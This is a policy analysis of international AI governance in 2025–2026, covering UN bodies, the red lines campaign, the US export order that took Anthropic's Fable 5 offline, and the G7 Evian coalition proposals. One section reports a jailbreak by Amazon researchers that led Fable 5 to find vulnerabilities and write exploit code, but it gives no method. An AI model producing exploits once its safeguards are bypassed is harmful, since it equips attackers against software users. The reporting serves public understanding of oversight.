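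He also announced an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. So the administration opposed global governance but wanted American institutions to shape the standards that others would use. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had supported "likeminded nations working together" while criticising burdensome regulations and Chinese influence in international forums. This policy was compatible with a small American-led coalition but not with a UN regulator.

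### The institute network drops "safety"

Government testers continued to cooperate despite these disputes. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco, its members wanted to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

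The British government said the new name reflected the network's evolving priorities. The name also dropped a word that the Trump administration disliked, and it describes a narrower task. Testers can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how much ability is too much. The narrower task made the work easier to continue, but it left no obvious body to set the shared risk thresholds that governments had promised at Seoul.

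The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. Britain's AI Security Institute summarises it in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators and builds on NIST's draft about benchmark tests. It covers four matters:

- how to define what an evaluation is for and choose suitable benchmarks
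- how to make results comparable, both when running the model and when scoring its answers
- how to improve capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can really do
- how to run the tests, keep logs and find errors

This is useful groundwork for the cyber test because it gives institutes a shared way to make their results comparable, but no institute or company has to follow it.

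Three members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the software around a model, in realistic conditions. The French institute recommended that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform. The Canadian institute argued for publishing an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous details, such as cyber datasets and ways around a model's safeguards. This approach could help allies with the problem of classified benchmarks. They could agree openly on how to build and score a hacking test and keep only the questions secret, although outsiders would still have to trust whoever held the questions.

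### Two UN bodies without regulatory powers

While the summits moved away from safety, the United Nations created two bodies in which every country could discuss AI. The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating them without a vote on 26 August 2025, carrying out a decision governments had made in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology.

One body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can tell governments how strong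 the evidence for a danger is, but not what to do about it. The resolution gives them no right to test models or demand information from companies.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other interested groups that lasts up to two days. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants can discuss safe AI, human rights, open models, help for developing countries and how different national rules fit together. Each meeting produces a summary by its two co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement. Only the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting have to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

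The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters and allows them only existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue their mandates during a review in its 2027–28 session. Their powers are weak, but the panel could still give countries without their own testing institutes a common account of the evidence.

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, the United Nations reported. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. No other G7 member voted against or abstained. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing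 countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote. A week later in Delhi, the United States endorsed a declaration alongside most of the countries it had opposed in the vote.

### A call for red lines by the end of 2026

Some scientists and former politicians wanted governments to go much further. In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, more than 200 people called for an international agreement on AI "red lines", things that no one may do with AI or allow an AI system to do. They included ten Nobel Prize winners and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though not the companies' chief executives, Transformer reported. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign.

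The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that they were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It left scientists and diplomats to decide what the red lines should be. The organisers' examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and on systems that copy themselves without human permission. They envisage a treaty, national laws to apply it, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance.

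The organisers report that the same six areas of concern came up independently at each workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than most to want them. People can also agree on an area of concern and still disagree about where to draw the line, as the companies' differing thresholds for biological weapons show.

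Signing the call did not commit anyone to much either. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, signed as an organisation, although by December 2025 it had not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

The campaign's plan for reaching an agreement soon ran into difficulty. The organisers hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit, but the declaration contains none. They also hoped that the UN Dialogue in July 2026 would produce an outcome document on red lines, but the meeting's mandate provides only for a co-chairs' summary. The UN bodies also cannot deal with military AI, so they were never a suitable place to settle the proposed limits on nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons.

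The organisers point out that middle powers and civil society produced a treaty banning landmines even though the largest military powers stayed out. This shows that a coalition can create binding law without the United States or China, but the precedent is less helpful for frontier AI because most of the developers are in those two countries. A treaty among other countries could restrict what those developers sell in its members' markets, but not what they build at home.

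By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted, and the separate Paris Declaration of November 2026 was voluntary. The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline, because a few weeks are not enough for a treaty with working enforcement. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which is much less demanding, had only one ratification more than two years after it opened for signature. The organisers' timetable was more modest than their public demand. By the end of the year, they wanted either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch them. Either would start work on a treaty but would not yet bind any government or developer.

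## June 2026: the American access order and the Evian summit

On 9 June 2026, six days before the Evian summit opened, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to both versions, and the company shut them down worldwide. Both were still offline when the G7 leaders met.

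### What the order said

The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the jailbreak was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

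Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an unnamed US official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. An unnamed person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Both could be true if the approval came before 9 June and the request to pause came after Amazon's warning.

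The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it inside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the text. The order covered all foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees, and treated Canada and Japan no better than China. Under the export rules, foreign nationals are people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, as well as organisations incorporated abroad, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

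Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. He gave no facts to support this. Anthropic understood the real concern to be the jailbreak. The official who spoke to Axios said instead that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Fortune relayed a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using Amazon's jailbreak, but the evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

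Anthropic's technical case against the order was fairly strong. In its tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Freifeld reported that by 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter backing the company's position.

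Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This gives some reason to suspect a grudge, but later in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, so it was probably worried about more than one company.

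### A weak legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that some of its exports now need a licence. Such letters normally concern specific customers who might be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented, and Lawfare said it was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

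Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal authorities cited in the letter. One is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. It applies to a defined set of countries, so it is a poor basis for restricting a customer in Germany. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

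Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives questioned the use of that provision on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the act, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

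More basically, using a model may not be an export. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

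For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that answering a prompt releases any technology. The department's best reply is probably that a rival with enough access could copy much of what a model can do through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. But under the export rules, giving a foreign national the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why copying an AI model through distillation, which takes more work, should count as one.

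Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled.

### Why a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Location would not have been enough, because the order also covered, for example, a French engineer working temporarily in California.

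Many requests also come from software that other companies have connected to Anthropic's models through an API, which lets one program call another. A coding tool or an automated agent, for example, can send requests on behalf of whoever is using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that they might have to find every such route and work out which foreign employees or contractors could reach the models through it. Anthropic could not have done that for all its customers on a Friday evening. Facing possible criminal penalties, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

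### How access returned

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter that dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and foreign governments still could not use the model.

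On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The licence requirement ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

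Anthropic published four commitments to the US government:

- to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
- to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary testing and security standard

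None of these involves checking whether users are foreign. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what had changed to address the department's concern about foreign access. The order restricted who could use the model, but the known fix changed what the model would do for all users, which makes it hard to believe that nationality was ever the main problem.

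The commitments also do not directly help allied governments. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on extending Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, American and foreign, even though the formal controls had ended that day. According to an update on 1 July, access to both models had been restored, but the update did not mention the foreign partners.

### Who sat at the lunch

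The summit ran from 15 to 17 June, in the middle of this dispute. All the G7 leaders attended, along with the presidents of the European Commission and the European Council. The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates came as guests, according to *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026).

AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch on the last day. President Macron counted around a dozen technology leaders from all the G7 countries, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bitter adds that a chief executive from India also attended, and he reads the guest list as a sign that the other members wanted AI industries of their own. Kirton notes that G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with company representatives only once before, at Deauville in 2011.

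At the lunch, the executives argued for a US-led coalition to set standards. Anthropic was in an odd position, because it was asking governments to cooperate on frontier AI while one of them was blocking its newest models.

### What the leaders agreed in writing

The leaders issued nine documents at Evian, on subjects including cancer, Ebola, drug trafficking and critical minerals, but none about AI. Kirton found 172 commitments in them, but none on AI in general and no reaffirmation of the leaders' Kananaskis promises on AI and quantum technology. He thinks this was partly because the United States had not yet decided what it wanted from common regulation.

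Frontier models do appear in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" of AI, including in the financial sector. They ask the G7 cyber expert group, which advises those officials on cyber risks to the financial system, to "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices". They also encourage more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. Kirton counts all the statement's commitments under economic growth, so his total for general AI commitments is zero.

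This request is reasonable when a model can find flaws in banking software. But the leaders set no deadline and did not ask anyone to test a model or write a standard. They also let the expert group decide how much to do by including the words "as appropriate".

The G7 leaders came closest to wording for an international testing standard in their call on children's online safety, where they say that research benefits from "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models". Bitter quotes this passage as an agreement about AI models generally, but leaves out the end of the sentence, which limits the purpose to measuring the "impact on minors' safety". The leaders promised to support such research and asked their ministers to review progress on the wider children's safety work by the end of 2026. The passage does not commit anyone to testing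 whether a model can, for example, break into a power grid, though a government could cite it as a precedent for common test methods.

None of the nine texts mentions the American order, access to American models or trusted partners. The growth statement calls on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but the surrounding sentences are about energy and other commodities, so the phrase probably doesn't apply to Fable 5.

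### What Macron said had been agreed

President Macron described a much bigger result at his closing press conference (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He said democracies had to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten their security, while still cooperating with each other. He said several of them would build "a platform for cooperation to jointly establish common standards" over the coming months, where they would also share information about security. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he added. Ministers were to finish the work at a September meeting that several leaders would also attend.

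This is better evidence than an anonymous briefing, because Macron, the summit's host, said it in public and any of the other leaders could have contradicted him. But it is still one leader's account. He did not name the democracies or say what the standards would cover, and he did not include the platform when he listed the nine texts the leaders had adopted unanimously. Most likely, the leaders agreed to keep talking about common standards, and Macron put this as strongly as he could.

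### The trusted partners scheme

Most of what is known about the trusted partners scheme comes from anonymous sources. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported for Reuters on 16 June that the leaders had discussed giving a limited number of partners access to American frontier models. A further Reuters story, carried by techpartner.news as *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), reported that the partners could be countries or companies and would use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. The order against Anthropic had prompted the discussion, and the scheme might have offered a way around the order.

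Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said on the record at the lunch that it was in the mutual interest of the United States and the EU for Europeans to use the best AI models, and pointed out that their financial systems are connected. A flaw that a European bank cannot find and fix could hurt American banks too. She was arguing for access and did not say that anyone had granted it.

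On 16 June, by contrast, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a claim that Washington would refuse to give the allies access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Human Events is a partisan outlet and was repeating someone else's story, so the claim deserves little weight. It is also compatible with the Reuters account, since allies can discuss a scheme that the United States does not intend to accept.

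The phrase "trusted partners" causes some confusion because American officials were using it for something else. In Executive Order 14409, it refers to those who receive a new model after the government has had early access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick used it in his letter of 26 June for the organisations on his Mythos 5 list. That list is the closest thing to a working version of the Evian idea.

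| | The scheme discussed at Evian | The Mythos 5 list of 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Unnamed sources; no published terms | A letter from the Commerce Secretary |
| Who qualifies | A limited number of non-US countries or companies | Named organisations, which Anthropic described as American |
| Which models | Advanced US models from firms such as Anthropic | Mythos 5 only |
| Purpose | Stronger cyber defences | Operating and defending critical infrastructure |
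| Safeguards | None published | "Appropriate safeguards", which the letter did not explain |
| Who decides | Not settled in public | The Commerce Secretary, who can change the list at any time |

The last row matters most to an ally. If the G7 chose the partners jointly, this would limit American discretion, at least politically. If the United States chose them alone, a country could lose its access as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did on 12 June. The leaders published nothing that settles which arrangement they had in mind. The Commerce Department controlled the licences, so it would probably make the decisions unless the United States agreed to give up some of that power.

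It is unclear whether governments turned the idea into a working scheme by December 2026. The most urgent reason for it disappeared on 1 July, when Fable 5 became available again to users everywhere. Allies could still want assured access to less restricted models such as Mythos 5, and a promise that the United States would not cut them off again.

The clearest later change came in October, when the Trump administration withdrew a request that American developers not share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. The institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's June launch, so the administration probably made the request after that. If so, Britain lost early access and then regained it, both through decisions made in Washington.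 Developers may now share their models with the institute but are not obliged to, and the change covers safety testing by one ally, not the use of American models for cyber defence.

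## The coalition proposed at Evian: members, tasks and leadership

The working lunch on 17 June was closed to the press, and no recording appears to be public. Accounts come from company statements, named participants and anonymous sources. All three leading executives wanted the United States in charge, but they described quite different organisations.

### What each executive proposed

Sam Altman's proposal is the best documented because OpenAI released excerpts from his remarks, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He told the leaders that technologists know a lot about AI but "don't have any special wisdom about humanity". In an OpenAI briefing quoted by CNBC (Nicol-Schwarz, 2026), he proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse models' capabilities and risks impartially,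 and give nations a place to cooperate.

Altman did not say in that passage who would lead the forum. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that the United States would lead it, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Altman wrote the same in the Financial Times two weeks later. He wanted the forum to include government representatives and independent technical experts, and to make AI available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

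Demis Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would ideally work closely with "the international democratic community", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). The Axios reporter confirmed key remarks from the lunch but did not explain how. Hassabis confirmed the substance of his request when he published a detailed plan under his own name on 14 July.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of its funding. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body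 would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis gave much less detail about the international part of this plan. He wrote that the American effort would be "a strong starting point" for shared international standards, but he proposed no seats for foreign governments. Allies that adopted the tests would be using ones written by American experts and companies.

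Dario Amodei's remarks are the hardest to confirm because Anthropic declined to comment and most of the detail comes from one unnamed person. That person told Nicol-Schwarz that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components that excludes China. Amodei also wanted them to work together on the dangers of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence.

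This account is believable because Amodei had published a similar programme earlier that month in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Fudan University summarises the essay's central international proposal as a "trusted coalition of the United States and its allies" that would coordinate on AI risks, share supply-chain resources and tighten export controls on chips. In domestic law, Amodei wants outside testers to examine models trained with more than a set amount of computing, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). The government could then block or reverse a model's deployment if the testers found an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three.

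Amodei's best-known line at the lunch was that leaders should "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings took it as a plea against different AI rules in different countries, while Axios took it as a call for democracies to stand together against authoritarian governments. Axios's reading fits better, because National Technology News' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei tells G7 to ‘resist temptation to splinter’ over AI*, relaying the Financial Times' anonymous sources, put the line next to a remark that democratic nations should come together to keep AI out of the wrong hands. Still, a coalition that shared models and tests would also give Anthropic more uniform rules, so Brookings was not wrong about the company's interest.

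The table combines what the executives reportedly proposed at Evian with what they published in June and July.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | The United States first, working with democracies | The United States and its democratic allies | Nations and companies that follow the rules |
| What members standardise | Tests for cyber, biological and other severe risks, and for deception | Responses to AI risks, access to models and controls on chips | Methods of testing, and analysis of capabilities and risks |
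| Who leads | A US body that industry mostly funds and the federal government oversees | The US government | The United States, with governments and independent experts taking part |
| What happens to those outside | Developers that fail the tests eventually lose the US market | China loses access to chips and critical components | They do not get the technology through the forum |

Amodei and Altman disagreed most about how to treat countries outside the coalition. Amodei wanted to keep the technology from China, while Altman said at the lunch that, with guardrails in place, "we must err toward human liberty" and let everyone on Earth benefit. Altman would still withhold something from countries that refused the rules. He would exclude a country for its conduct, whereas Amodei would do so mainly because of its political system and its rivalry with the United States.

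The executives also disagreed about who should have the final say over a model's release. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei proposes a government agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block models from the start, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body. An ally negotiating with the coalition would therefore want to know whether it was dealing with American officials or an organisation funded by American companies.

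### How the leaders responded

Two people told Nicol-Schwarz that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, summed this up as "Canada said yes". That is too strong, because Carney's office did not comment and agreeing that a country could lead is different from agreeing to join. On his way to the summit, Carney had said that the shutdown of Anthropic's models showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. These positions are compatible, since Canada could accept American leadership on test methods while trying to depend less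 on American models.

An OpenAI official said that Carney had compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The G20 created the board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It coordinates national financial regulators but has no legal power over them, and China is a member. If Carney meant the comparison seriously, he had in mind a body closer to Altman's forum than to Amodei's coalition.

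President Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said America was leading China and had to be careful with AI. He did not say whether he supported a standards body. Ursula von der Leyen said Europe and the United States had "shared security interests and a common responsibility to lead", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). President Macron similarly described a platform on which democracies would jointly set standards. He and von der Leyen both described shared leadership, which is not what the executives had asked for.

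Lehane was more positive. He said the other leaders had acknowledged that the United States "certainly could play the lead role", and that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum. He spoke for a company that wanted the forum, so his account is weak evidence of what the governments had accepted. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, described a consensus on "figuring out a way to align standards between the democracies", according to Hemmadi (2026). He was probably right that the people at the lunch had agreed to look for a way to align their standards, but they had not yet found one.

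### Where the idea came from

OpenAI's leaders first made a more universal proposal. In 2023 they suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*.

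By July 2024 Altman wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" to make sure a democratic vision of AI prevailed, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). Fortune (2024) lists his four steps: security measures to protect the coalition's lead, many more data centres and power plants, a policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new ways to set global norms. Much of this was industrial policy that would also help OpenAI grow.

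OpenAI has consistently favoured American leadership since 2024, but its view of China's place has shifted back and forth. In May 2026 Lehane suggested a global body in which China could take part, and said one way to start was to link the US testing centre with other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). After the Evian lunch a month later, he spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries".

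Amodei has changed his mind less. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support. He hoped that eventually even the adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than competing. In 2026 he described a similar coalition, with more emphasis on handling the risks of AI together.

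Researchers had meanwhile been designing clubs of states, drawing on an idea from climate policy. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus argued that climate agreements fail because countries can benefit from others' emissions cuts without making their own. He proposed a club whose members cut emissions and penalise countries that stay out by charging tariffs on their exports. Robert Trager and colleagues applied similar logic to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international organisation to certify states whose regulation met agreed standards. Members could restrict trade with uncertified states. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and stop other countries from undercutting both efforts.

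Nordhaus and Trager would let any state, including China, join if it met the rules. Amodei's coalition chooses its members partly by their form of government. Choosing members this way makes it easier to share sensitive technology inside the group, but it weakens the incentive that makes a club work, because a country that can never qualify has no reason to change its behaviour.

### Testing the case for a small coalition

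Supporters of a small coalition expect a few governments to agree faster than many. The Delhi declaration supports this view, since its many signatories committed to almost nothing. But some of the sharpest disagreements about frontier AI have been inside the G7. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. In writing, the leaders at Evian supported common standards for assessing AI models only for research on children's safety. European law already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, while President Trump's order on testing rules out mandatory licensing, a difference that limiting the coalition to a few countries does not resolve.

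The coalition could begin with measurement. The ten-member institute network agreed on guidance for evaluations despite disputes among its governments, so a small group could probably agree quickly on how to test a model for hacking ability. It is much less clear that the group could agree on what to do if the results are worrying.

The coalition would also have to control enough of the AI supply chain to have influence, and the G7 alone does not. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korea makes much of the fast memory. Taiwan would be an especially awkward member because no G7 government recognises it as a state. The Pax Silica declaration has already brought together a larger group for supply chains, with 24 governments according to Brookings. Brookings also argues that no country, including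 the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone.

Even a coalition that included all the right chipmakers could not control models that people have already downloaded. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis predicted that open-source models could have today's cyber capabilities, and much graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months. The G7 countries also have weaknesses, including the reliance on Chinese energy supply chains that *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes.

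Anthropic replies that if the United States and its allies stop companies from evading chip controls and copying models through distillation, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would give them time to fix software flaws before hostile users had an equally capable model. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from these measures. The argument still seems reasonable as long as members use the time for defence. But it supports controls on chips and model access much more directly than it supports shared standards, and the United States could impose many of those controls without a coalition.

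Supporters then expect other countries to follow. Altman and Lehane would reward those that do with access to frontier models. The money-laundering standards that the G7 started in 1989 are a good precedent, since they now reach far beyond its members. But access is attractive only if it is dependable. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order of 12 June cut off everyone, including cyber defenders in partner countries. A government that had joined a coalition to get this access would still have lost it. On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister offered an alternative, an AI organisation open to all countries (Quartz, 2026).

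Some potential followers also doubt the companies' motives. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who was at the lunch, told Politico afterwards that "owning the standards and enforcing them" is how a company becomes unassailable in other countries. Brookings makes the related point that conflicting national rules would break up the single large market that makes AI so profitable. OpenAI openly wants uniform rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned that a patchwork of American state laws would slow the building of a "global democratic AI stack", and presented a national standard as the basis for an international one.

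Critics fear the result will be regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain companies end up protecting them from competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, as Axios pointed out, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

Common rules can be good even if companies have a commercial interest in them. Repeating the same dangerous-capability test in 20 countries would waste scarce experts' time and burden small developers most. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which would cover most start-ups but not a small company that builds a frontier model. Brookings proposes bringing civil society into the process and extending the standards to how companies treat competitors and customers. The companies' response to the second proposal would be a good test of their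 motives, because it would cost them the most.

Mensch runs a competitor, so he has a commercial interest as well. His objection applies mainly to a body in which Americans write the standards and others adopt them, which is fairly close to what Hassabis published in July. It would be much weaker against a body in which France or Japan could block a test they thought unfair.

The last assumption is that the coalition could achieve its purpose without China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) describes the proposed coalition as "a kind of NATO for AI", but excluding a rival, which suits a military alliance, leaves a gap in a safety standard. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, so a hacker stopped by a coalition's safeguards could have used a model from outside it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis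 Hassabis issues call to action* adds that it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body.

One reply is that most frontier developers are American, so a coalition that required testing only from its own members' companies would still cover a large part of the danger. Another is that a coalition could negotiate with China later from a stronger position. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and thinks a larger lead would help those talks.

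The reply about American developers is convincing, but only for dangers that come from the coalition's own models. The reply about negotiating later is weaker, because China might respond to tighter chip controls by investing more in its own chips and refusing to talk. The Decoder also criticises Amodei's approach as Cold War thinking. Altman's favourite precedent, the IAEA, is further evidence against negotiating later, since it worked during the Cold War because the Soviet Union was a member.

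A coalition without China could make American and European models safer and might delay the spread of dangerous ones. But it could not on its own stop a capable Chinese developer from releasing a model that anyone can download, so its members would eventually have to deal with China.

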